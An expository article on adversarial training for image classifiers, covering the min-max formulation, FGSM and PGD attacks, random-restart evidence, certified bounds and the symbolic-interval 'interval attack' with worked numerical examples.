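# Limits of adversarial training against restricted classes of attackers, and the gradient-based attacks that expose them

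## Adversarial training and the attackers it assumes

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to resist inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters the training inputs to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (2026) that researchers have studied and benchmarked this family of defences more than any other.

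An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within allowed limits, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint noise to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The noise changed each colour value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference.

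Their explanation starts from a unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input with a positive weight is raised by ε and every input with a negative weight is lowered by ε, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though each value changes by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.007 can move the sum by more than a thousand times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

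### Three limits on the attacker

A claim of robustness makes sense only with limits on the attacker, because an attacker who could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon would always succeed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone proposing a defence to state their assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For adversarial training, it helps to separate the changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows, and how the attacker searches for a change that works. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes nearly the same division, splitting capability into constraints, knowledge and computational effort. Below, an attacker class means all the attackers who fit one choice of these limits.

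The perturbation set S contains all the changes an attacker may make to an input. In most of the literature it is an ℓ∞ ball, which means the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. On MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, the usual ε is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 76 of 255 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is usually 8 of 255 levels. This choice assumes that such small changes don't alter the true class. The assumption fails when ε is large enough, since an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Carlini and colleagues concede that such sets match real threats poorly, but defend them as well-defined test cases and think a model that fails on them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

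A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker doesn't but may be able to query the model, or train a similar one and attack that instead. Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. This assumption is also practical because a model that is robust to white-box attackers is robust to black-box ones too, but the reverse isn't always true.

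An attacker who knows everything about a model must still search for an adversarial example. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even an attacker who only pushes each pixel fully up or fully down has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations to choose from. Practical attacks therefore follow the gradient of the model's loss, which shows how to make small changes to the pixels that raise the loss fastest. An attack that uses gradients but no higher derivatives is called a first-order attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compare limiting attackers to first-order methods with the assumption in modern cryptography that attackers can carry out only a feasible amount of computation.

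The limit on search seems the hardest of the three to defend. Deployment conditions may keep attackers from seeing a model's parameters or making large changes to its inputs, but they don't keep anyone from devising a better search algorithm.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula, which has since become the standard statement of the problem:

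min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the input. E is the average over the data. L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The cross-entropy is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%.

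In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the model fixed and looks for the allowed change that increases the loss the most. In the outer minimisation, training adjusts the parameters to make the loss after that change small.

A good exact solution to the formula would guarantee robustness. If the true maximum loss for an image is below 0.69, the model gives the correct label more than half the probability at every point in the perturbation set, so the image has no adversarial example there. But finding this maximum is NP-hard for neural networks, so in practice everyone approximates it.

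The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss as a straight slope around x. On a straight slope the best change within an ℓ∞ ball moves every pixel by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a single backward pass computes it. FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, because the gradient has the same direction at every input with a given label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the error rose to 99%.

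In a deep network the slope bends, and one long step can land in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point in it. For an ℓ∞ ball, projection clips each pixel to its permitted range. If a pixel's original value is 100 and ε = 8, that range is 92 to 108. If the attack starts the pixel at 105 with α = 2 and the gradient is positive, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which is clipped to 108. It can decrease again if the gradient later changes sign. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and a new run from another random point is called a restart.

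### One step of training

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues train with ε = 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2. For each batch, the program moves every image to a random point in its own ball and runs the seven steps against the current network. It then computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, takes the gradient of that loss with respect to θ while holding the altered images fixed, and changes θ slightly to reduce the loss. Because this update changes the network, the program discards the altered images and starts the attack again for the next batch. Each update takes about eight forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one.

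The worst change to an image depends on θ, so it is not obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst point gives a direction of descent for the whole min-max problem if the function is smooth and the worst point is exact. Neither condition quite holds here, because the networks have kinks and PGD returns only an approximate worst point. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on altered images fell steadily throughout training.

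Adding random noise to training images takes almost no computation compared with running an attack, but it gives much less protection, even when the noise stays within the same limits. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, using FGSM as the training attack. Their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random changes of plus or minus ε in each pixel, and 17.9% after adversarial training. The attack finds the few directions that strongly affect the model's output, and random noise almost never points in them. This selectivity also makes the result of adversarial training depend on the attack, because the model trains only on the points that the attack finds.

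That dependence is already visible in the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. They measured its accuracy under several attackers, all with ε = 8:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
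| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on unaltered images | 86.0% |

The network and the perturbation set are the same in every row, but accuracy under attack ranges from 45.8% to 86.0%, depending on what the attacker knows and how they search. Thirteen more steps of the attack used in training lower the network's accuracy by 4.2 points.

### Bounds on the worst case

Each of those figures comes from an attack that may have missed something, and the size of the possible error has a simple structure. For any model, any input and any perturbation set:

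loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss given by a sound bound

The left half holds because the attack returns a point in the perturbation set, and the maximum over that set is at least as large as the value at any point in it.

The right half is computed differently, using a sound bound, which is a range certain to contain every output the model can give over a region of inputs. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. The loss for the least favourable outputs in the final range is at least as high as the loss any allowed change can cause.

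The drawback of interval arithmetic is that its range usually includes outputs the model never gives. For example, if a network subtracts one unit from another, and both equal an input x between −1 and 1, the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the units as if they vary independently, so it returns a range from −2 to 2.

*MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of training by the attackers they assume. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and assumes an attacker who searches with first-order gradients. Training on sound bounds, which most later papers call certified training, minimises an upper bound on that loss and allows the attacker unlimited information and computing power, provided he stays inside the perturbation set.

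The same ordering applies to accuracy, with the ends reversed, since a higher loss means fewer correct answers. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under the attacks tried, and it is an upper limit on the true figure. Certified accuracy is the share that someone has proved safe over the whole set, and it is a lower limit. (Wang and colleagues speak of estimated and verified robust accuracy.)

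Suppose a model is tested on 100 images and gets 40 wrong, either from the start or under one of the attacks. A verification program then proves 45 of the remaining 60 safe. True robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. The other 15 images are undecided because they may be safe but unproven, or they may have adversarial examples that no attack has found. Using a stronger attack can only lower the 60, while a tighter bound can only raise the 45, and neither changes the model. If an attack broke one of the 45, the proof or the code would contain a mistake, and *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses attacks to check for this.

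In practice the gap can be far wider than 15 points. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports both limits for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at ε = 2/255. The adversarially trained network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, which runs a fixed set of four attacks. The verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, proved 1.2% of images safe for this network. The other network, trained on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, reached 70.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.4% certified accuracy. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, so the ranges are approximate, but the difference between the networks is too large for that to matter. The first network scores slightly higher under attack, but its true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere below 73%, while the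 second's is known to within about six points.

These results do not prove that the first network is weak. A proof may fail because the bound is loose or the program ran out of time, and it is impossible to tell from De Palma's numbers which proofs failed for these reasons and which failed because an adversarial example exists.

Most published figures give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares certified accuracies at the same ε, and the highest is 40.39%. That result comes from a different network with a specialised architecture, so 40.39% and 75.28% are not the lower and upper limits for a single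 model.

Adversarial training lowers the left end of the inequality, the loss that the attack finds, but showing that the worst-case loss is also low takes further evidence. An image with a loss of 0.1 under seven-step PGD may have a true worst-case loss of 0.12, or of 12. Training can lower the loss under attack either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for the attack to find. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) warns that the optimiser may be drawn towards the second, because the training objective looks best where the attack falls furthest short of the maximum loss.

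Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD can stand in for all first-order attacks, which would narrow the problem considerably. In *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) regarded robustness to unknown attacks as an open question even for networks that hold up well against PGD. The inequality alone is not enough to determine which view is right, or how much a low loss against the training attack reveals about attacks that nobody has tried.

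## The random-restart evidence for PGD as the strongest gradient attack

The conjecture that PGD can stand in for all first-order attacks rests mainly on an experiment with random restarts. Earlier researchers who had posed adversarial training as a min-max problem thought the inner maximisation was intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, as FGSM does. They had reason to think so, because a deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and each run of PGD finds only one of them. One run is about as good as another if nearly all the maxima are equally high, but the result is partly luck if their heights vary widely.

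### Two million runs

Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and attacked each on a normally trained network and on an adversarially trained one. For each image and network, they drew 100,000 points uniformly at random from the ℓ∞ ball around the image, ran PGD from every point until the loss stopped rising, and plotted the final losses as a histogram. They did two million runs in total.

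The histograms were narrow and had no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the normal ones. In a smaller set of plots, with 20 runs per image, the loss rose at a similar pace from every start and soon levelled off.

The end points of the runs were about as far apart as random points in the ball, which suggests that the histogram was not narrow simply because every run had ended on the same peak. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.3, random points are a Euclidean distance of about 6.9 apart, while opposite corners of the ball are 16.8 apart. The angles between end points were close to 90°, as is typical of random directions in high dimensions. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, as one would expect between separate peaks, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the changes PGD found ran against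 the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have led away from them.

A much cruder search also finds many local maxima of the loss. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper on global optimisation, uses a search that starts from the unaltered image, raises one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, and keeps the change unless the loss falls. Runs on the same CIFAR-10 image with different random seeds ended at different perturbations. The surprising part of the 2017 result is therefore that the maxima have similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the common belief that ordinary training works because the many local minima of the training loss have similar values.

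### The conjecture and its limits

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They consider this class broad enough to matter because machine learning relies on first-order methods for the vast majority of its optimisation problems. They expect the guarantee to be even stronger against black-box attackers. The latest version of the paper calls the training attack a "reliable" first-order adversary, where an earlier version called it "optimal".

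They model their attacker on the polynomially bounded adversary from cryptography, who can solve only problems that take at most polynomial time. But they limit the attacker's information instead of his computing time because, they argue, nobody yet understands the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems well enough.

The analogy with cryptography is loose. The cryptographic class includes every fast algorithm, including those not yet invented, and cryptographers often support a scheme by proving that breaking it would also solve a problem, such as factoring, that others have long tried and failed to solve. Restricting an attacker to gradients doesn't limit computing time. The attacker could evaluate gradients on a grid fine enough to find every high peak in the loss, so the conjecture must also limit effort. The evidence for the conjecture also comes largely from the record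 of a single algorithm.

Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist, but claim that first-order methods will have trouble finding them, since 100,000 restarts found none. This is much weaker than claiming that no such maxima exist, which would mean that a network that withstands PGD is safe from every attacker who stays inside the perturbation set. If they do exist but gradients rarely lead to them, an attacker could still find them with a different search method.

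In the slides for his talk *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry first infers from the concentrated values that the maxima PGD finds are close to the global ones. He later warns that there could be much better maxima that first-order methods cannot easily reach. The warning seems to fit the evidence better, because a narrow spread among the maxima PGD reaches reveals little about the ones it doesn't reach.

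The difference matters for training too, since Danskin's theorem assumes an exact worst point. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to a smaller set S′, in which the peak PGD found is the highest. The training step then lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to S′, but it may not lower a higher peak elsewhere in the ball.

To further support the conjecture, they tested their trained networks against other attacks. The MNIST network kept 94.0% accuracy against an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss function, and 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts. The lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8%. They knew of no earlier networks that had reached such accuracy against so broad a set of attacks.

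The paper's CIFAR-10 figure has held up fairly well, though it has long been surpassed as a record. RobustBench lists the paper's model at 44.04% under AutoAttack. The leaderboard ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, and the top model scores 73.71%. The second-ranked model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% by the leaderboard's measure.

### What restarts can rule out

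Suppose PGD reaches an adversarial example from a fraction p of the starting points in the ball. The probability that N independent random starts all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If each restart succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N = 100,000 restarts fail is less than 0.01% when p is one in 10,000, 37% when p is one in 100,000, and 90% when p is one in a million. Observing 100,000 failures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any p above about three in 100,000. That is a strong result for one image on one network, provided the attacker draws starting points uniformly at random.

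It is harder to generalise from five images per dataset. If a third of all test images had a much higher peak that 100,000 restarts would reveal, a random sample of five would still miss all of those images 13% of the time.

Published accuracy figures cover far more images but use far fewer starts. The 89.3% figure used 20 starts, which would miss an adversarial example 12% of the time even if one start in ten led to it. More starts can only lower the measured accuracy, and several evaluations have tested by how much. MadryLab's *MNIST challenge* (2017), a public contest to break a network trained by the same method, lists results for one start and for 50. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues used up to 10,000 starts on an MNIST network they had trained with PGD. Mosbach also tested the CIFAR-10 network from *Using Pre-Training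 Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) with 1,000 starts.

| Network | Source | One start | Many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | 91.8% | 89.3% (20 starts) |
| MNIST | MadryLab | 92.52% | 89.62% (50 starts) |
| MNIST | Mosbach and colleagues | 92.7% | 88.0% (10,000 starts) |
| CIFAR-10 | *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* | 57.2% | 52.9% (1,000 starts) |

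The last row is approximate because the test with 1,000 starts used a subset of 1,000 images. On that network, raising the number of steps to 100 without restarts lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points, so extra steps were not a substitute for restarts.

These drops are compatible with the narrow histograms because a narrow range of losses can straddle the point at which the predicted label changes. With ten classes, the label is certainly right if the loss is below 0.69 and certainly wrong if it is above 2.30, where the correct class has less than a 10% probability and some other class must have more. Between these values, whether the label is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. An image whose runs all end in that range can be classified correctly after some starts and incorrectly after others, even if the loss has no much higher peak.

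How tightly the losses concentrate also depends on the network. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses from 10,000 restarts on an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, a defence that regularises the network's outputs in place of adversarial training. For some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss. With only a handful of restarts, the histograms for those images would have looked narrow too.

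Restarts take a lot of compute, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that most papers don't test with them for that reason. The same paper calls their effect on reported robustness marginal, though drops of three to five points are large compared with the differences between many neighbouring leaderboard entries. It also offers a way to reduce the compute needed. PGD with a fixed step size can return to a point it has already visited and then repeat the same loop for the rest of the run. Detecting the loop and using the remaining steps for a new start makes the attack stronger with the same amount of compute.

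In one recent case, restarts demonstrably missed adversarial examples. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits the sum of all pixel changes and compares attacks with and without an additional cap of 64/255 on each change. Every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without the cap. On 700 ImageNet photographs, a single run of a PGD variant succeeded on 92.71% with the cap and 88.71% without it. After five runs, the figures were 94.43% and 92.43%, and for 18 photographs the capped search had found an adversarial example while the uncapped search had found none, even though the same example was available to it.

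### Why the fraction may be tiny

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) explains that the starting point can decide whether PGD succeeds, even for a linear classifier with a single input. In its three-class example, moving the input far enough left makes one wrong class win, while moving it right brings the other wrong class closer to winning but never makes it win. The loss rises in both directions, so PGD goes left and succeeds from half of the starting points, and goes right and fails from the other half. With two random starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

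They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and ran PGD from two starting points on each. It found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was within reach. PGD also did worse with fewer wrong classes within reach when the classifiers had more than three classes. Good classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach, so restarts may be least reliable on the networks that most need careful testing.

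In that example p is one half, but in 784 dimensions it can easily be far smaller. If PGD reaches a high peak only when 20 particular pixels each start in the right half of their range, then p is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, even though fewer than 3% of the pixels matter. A loose condition on each pixel can also make p tiny if it applies to every pixel. For example, a box that spans 98% of every pixel's range fills only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about one part in 7.6 million.

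The share of points in a region that are themselves adversarial is a related quantity, and measurements of it are also very small. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate this share and note that adversarial points are typically too rare to count by plain random sampling. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) estimates that a random perturbation changes the answer of a small MNIST network with a probability between about 1 in 10 million and 3 in 10,000, depending on the setting.

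Those shares can greatly understate p, however, because PGD moves away from its starting point. With 40 steps of 0.01, it can move a pixel by 0.4 within a range 0.6 wide. Mosbach and colleagues reduced a normally trained MNIST network's accuracy to 0.0% with a single PGD start per image. Adversarial examples can therefore be extremely rare among random points even when nearly every PGD run reaches one. The calculation makes a p of one in a million plausible for some images on a robust network, but it doesn't establish that any image has such a p.

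An attacker can also choose better starting points. The attack in *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) first moves each point to push the network's outputs in a random direction, then begins the usual gradient ascent. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, these starts were more effective than the same number of ordinary random ones. The method uses only gradients, so the conjecture covers it, but the formula for uniform starts does not apply to it. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 starts on two MNIST images. PGD failed every time, while an attack that first searched for promising regions succeeded from more than half of the starts.

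## How the interval attack works

The interval attack, which succeeded on those two images, comes from *MixTrain* (Wang et al., 2018, revised 2019). It differs from PGD mainly in how it picks a starting point. A uniformly random start is chosen without using the model, and the gradient there describes the loss only very close to that point. The interval attack computes a sound bound on the model's outputs over a region around the current point and moves in the direction that raises the bound. After several such moves, it runs ordinary PGD from the resulting point.

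### Bounds written as formulas

The attack requires bounds that have a slope with respect to the input. Symbolic interval propagation provides them by enclosing each unit between two linear functions of the input values, whereas interval arithmetic gives only two fixed numbers for each output.

Wang, Pei and colleagues developed the method in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* for ReluVal, a program that proves safety properties of neural networks. They illustrate it with a tiny network that steers a drone away from an intruder. The intruder's distance x lies between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y lies between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, and a second computes x + y. The output, the steering angle, is the first minus the second and must stay below 20.

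Interval arithmetic again treats the two units as independent. It subtracts a range of 5 to 11 from one of 11 to 27 and gets 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove safety. The symbolic method subtracts the units' formulas before substituting numbers. The result, x + 2y, ranges from 6 to 16, so the network is safe.

In an image classifier, the input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so a single formula describes it exactly. In later layers, each unit has a lower and an upper formula that bound its value. To get the upper formula for a unit in the next layer, the program multiplies positive weights by the upper formulas of the previous layer and negative weights by the lower ones. For the lower formula, it does the reverse. The extreme values of a linear formula over a box are easy to find, because each pixel can be set to one end of its range according to the sign of its coefficient.

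The difficulty comes from the ReLU, the function that most of these networks apply at each hidden unit. It returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the formula for the input ranges over [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the formula passes through unchanged. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the output has a bend that no single linear formula can reproduce. ReluVal then replaces the formula with the constant bounds 0 and u, so the bounds at that unit no longer depend on the pixels.

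Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keep part of that dependence. Their program, Neurify, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · Eq ≤ ReLU(Eq) ≤ u/(u − l) · (Eq − l)

The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph, which are 0 at Eq = l and u at Eq = u. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Each line is off by at most −ul/(u − l), and they prove that no other linear bound has a smaller maximum error. For example, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, the slope is 0.25 and the maximum error is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for ReluVal's constants. In their tests, the parallel lines cut on average 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's method.

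The new range is an improvement, but *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that it does not lie entirely inside the old one. In the same example, the lower line falls to −0.375 at Eq = l, although a ReLU never returns a negative value.

The factor u/(u − l) is the fraction of the range from l to u in which the unit is on. In an ordinary gradient, each ReLU contributes a factor of 1 if it is on at the current point and 0 if it is off. The parallel lines replace that 1 or 0 with this fraction, so a unit that is off at the current point but could be on elsewhere in the region still contributes to the slope.

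### The interval gradient

If every unit has parallel upper and lower bounds, each output does too, and the interval gradient is the slope those two bounds share. Wang and colleagues give the example of an output that lies between 2x and 2x + 3 for x in [0, 1], where the interval gradient is 2. For an MNIST image, the interval gradient is a list of 784 slopes, one for each pixel.

In deeper layers, the bounds can be kept parallel or made tighter. Suppose x ranges over [0, 2] and the input to a ReLU lies between x − 1 and x + 3, so that it ranges from −1 to 5 over the whole region. Using the factor 5/6 for both formulas gives the parallel bounds 5/6 · (x − 1) and 5/6 · (x + 4). The bounds can be tighter because the upper formula, x + 3, is always positive and can pass through unchanged, and the lower one ranges from −1 to 1 and needs a factor of only 1/2. This gives 1/2 · (x − 1) and x + 3,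 with slopes of 0.5 and 1.

For n bounds Eq₁ to Eqₙ that are not parallel, Wang and colleagues take the average slope:

g_I = (1/n) · Σ dEqᵢ/dx

In the example, this gives 0.75. Wang and colleagues offer the average as one choice that worked well in practice, and their poster gives the slope of the worst-case bound as an alternative.

The interval gradient, which is a single direction, is easy to confuse with the gradient interval that ReluVal also computes. The gradient interval is a range that contains every ordinary gradient the network can have in a region, and ReluVal uses it to decide which input range to split first.

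### A worked example

Suppose an attacker controls one input x, which may take any value from −1 to 1, and wants to make this function positive:

g(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) + 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) − 1

One can think of g as the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It falls from −0.5 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 0 and stays flat until x = 0.5. Then it climbs steeply, crosses zero at x = 0.75 and reaches 1 at x = 1. All the adversarial examples lie above x = 0.75.

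If PGD starts at −0.1, the gradient is −0.5, so PGD moves left and stops at the edge of the perturbation set, where g = −0.5. If it starts between 0 and 0.5, the gradient is zero and it doesn't move. It succeeds only from starting points above 0.5, which make up a quarter of the range.

The bounds over the whole range [−1, 1] come from the two units:

| Unit | l | u | u/(u − l) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
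|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−x) | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5x | −0.5x + 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25x − 0.125 | 0.25x + 0.25 |

Multiplying the rows by 0.5 and 4, adding them and subtracting 1 gives

0.75x − 1.5 ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.25

The interval gradient is 0.75, so it points right, towards the adversarial examples. With ReluVal's constants, the same calculation would only bound g between −1 and 1.5, which would give no slope to follow.

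Over the smaller region [−0.5, 0.5], the input to the second unit never rises above zero, so that unit contributes nothing. The bounds become −0.25x − 1 and −0.25x − 0.875. The interval gradient is now −0.25 and points left, as the ordinary gradient did at −0.1.

For a network with a single input and a single hidden layer, the interval gradient is the average slope of g across the region, which is the difference between its values at the two ends divided by the width. This explains both results, since the average slope is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 over [−1, 1] and (−1 + 0.75)/1 = −0.25 over [−0.5, 0.5]. The steep climb affects the average only if the region includes some of it.

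### The algorithm

The attack has to choose a width for the region at every step. Wang and colleagues note that a region that is too small contains too little information about the surroundings, while one that is too large makes the bounds so loose that their slope can point the wrong way. Their solution is to use the smallest region that might contain an adversarial example. Starting from the original input x, the attack proceeds as follows:

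1. Place a small region of half-width ε₀ around the current point.
2. Compute the bounds. As long as they prove that the whole region is safe, multiply the half-width by a fixed factor and try again, but stop at ε/2.
3. Compute the interval gradient over the resulting region and move the current point by α times that gradient.
4. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value.
5. If the model now gets the input wrong, return it. Otherwise go back to step 1, up to a set number of times.
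6. Run PGD from the last point.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the cap in step 2 limits the half-width to 0.15, so the region covers at most half of each pixel's allowed range.

The cap can make the attack fail, as it does in the worked example. The perturbation set is [−1, 1], so ε is 1 and the half-width cannot exceed 0.5. From a start at −0.1, the widest region allowed is [−0.6, 0.4]. Its interval gradient is −0.3, so the attack moves left and fails, as PGD did. Without the cap, the region would grow until its right end reached 0.75, and the slope would be about 0.31, which would send the attack right.

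With the cap in place, the interval gradient points to the right from every start above 1/18, or about 0.06. Given enough steps, the attack succeeds from 47% of starting points, compared with 25% for PGD. Much of the gain comes from the flat stretch between 0 and 0.5, where the ordinary gradient is zero but the region usually includes part of the climb. The interval attack still depends on where it starts, and on the two MNIST images it failed from some of its 100,000 random starts.

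The interval attack is also slow. For each hidden unit, it computes formulas with 784 coefficients, where an ordinary forward pass computes one number, and step 2 may repeat the calculation several times. In the time that 20 iterations of the interval attack took, PGD ran about 7,200 iterations on a network with 1,024 hidden units and about 42,000 on one with 10,240. To match PGD in the same time, each interval iteration therefore has to make as much progress as hundreds or thousands of PGD iterations.

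Both papers define the interval gradient as the slope of the output bounds, but their algorithms compute different things. The 2018 version differentiates the worst-case loss, which is the loss the model would have if every output took its least favourable value in the region. The 2019 version differentiates the output bound itself. In the worked example, with g in place of the loss, the worst value over [−1, 1] is g(1) = 1. If the region shifts slightly to the right, that value rises four times as fast as the region moves. The 2018 calculation gives this slope at the worst end of the region, here 4, while the 2019 calculation gives the average slope across the region, here 0.75.

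The two versions also treat multiple classes differently. The cross-entropy loss combines the upper bounds of all the wrong classes, giving more weight to higher bounds, so two classes with equal bounds can cancel out if their gradients point in opposite directions. The 2019 version avoids this if it follows the bound of only one class, and the natural choice is the wrong class with the highest upper bound.

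### Why the attack ends with PGD

Interval gradients are good for choosing an area but poor at finding the exact peak. A second small function shows why:

h(x) = x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.6)

Suppose the function h(x) equals x up to x = 0.6 and then falls with a slope of −3, and the attacker follows the interval gradient with a half-width fixed at 0.15. The average slope is zero when a quarter of the region lies beyond the peak, so the search settles at x = 0.525, where h = 0.525. If the model fails only where h exceeds 0.55, the search has stopped just short of an adversarial example. PGD started at the same point has a gradient of 1 and climbs to the peak, where h = 0.6 and the model fails.

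The shortfall in this example is half the half-width, so a narrower region would reduce it in proportion. Wang and colleagues also describe the error as proportional to the size of the input range, which is why they adjust the region at every step. Taking the smallest region that the bounds can't prove safe helps, but it doesn't solve the problem in a deep network. According to Wang and colleagues, errors at early units propagate and can grow exponentially with depth. A region may therefore fail the safety test even though it contains no adversarial example, much as interval arithmetic gave a maximum steering angle of 22 for the drone when the true maximum was 16.

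Treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for every ReLU that might be either would remove the error completely, but n such units produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and exact solvers that split this way can be very slow. PGD evaluates the network itself at each point, without computing bounds, so it can finish the search with little computation once it starts in the right area. Its result is also a concrete input that anyone can check by running the model.

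### What counts as first-order

Wang and colleagues present the attack as evidence against the conjecture that no first-order attacker does much better than PGD. In 2018, they counted any attacker that uses the network's first-order gradients as first-order, and wrote that the interval gradient "relies only on first-order information" and takes little computation compared with second derivatives. Wang, Chen and colleagues also call it "a new first-order attack" in *Interval Attack*, the page that accompanies their code. They are right if "first-order" refers only to the order of the derivative, since the slope of a line is a first derivative.

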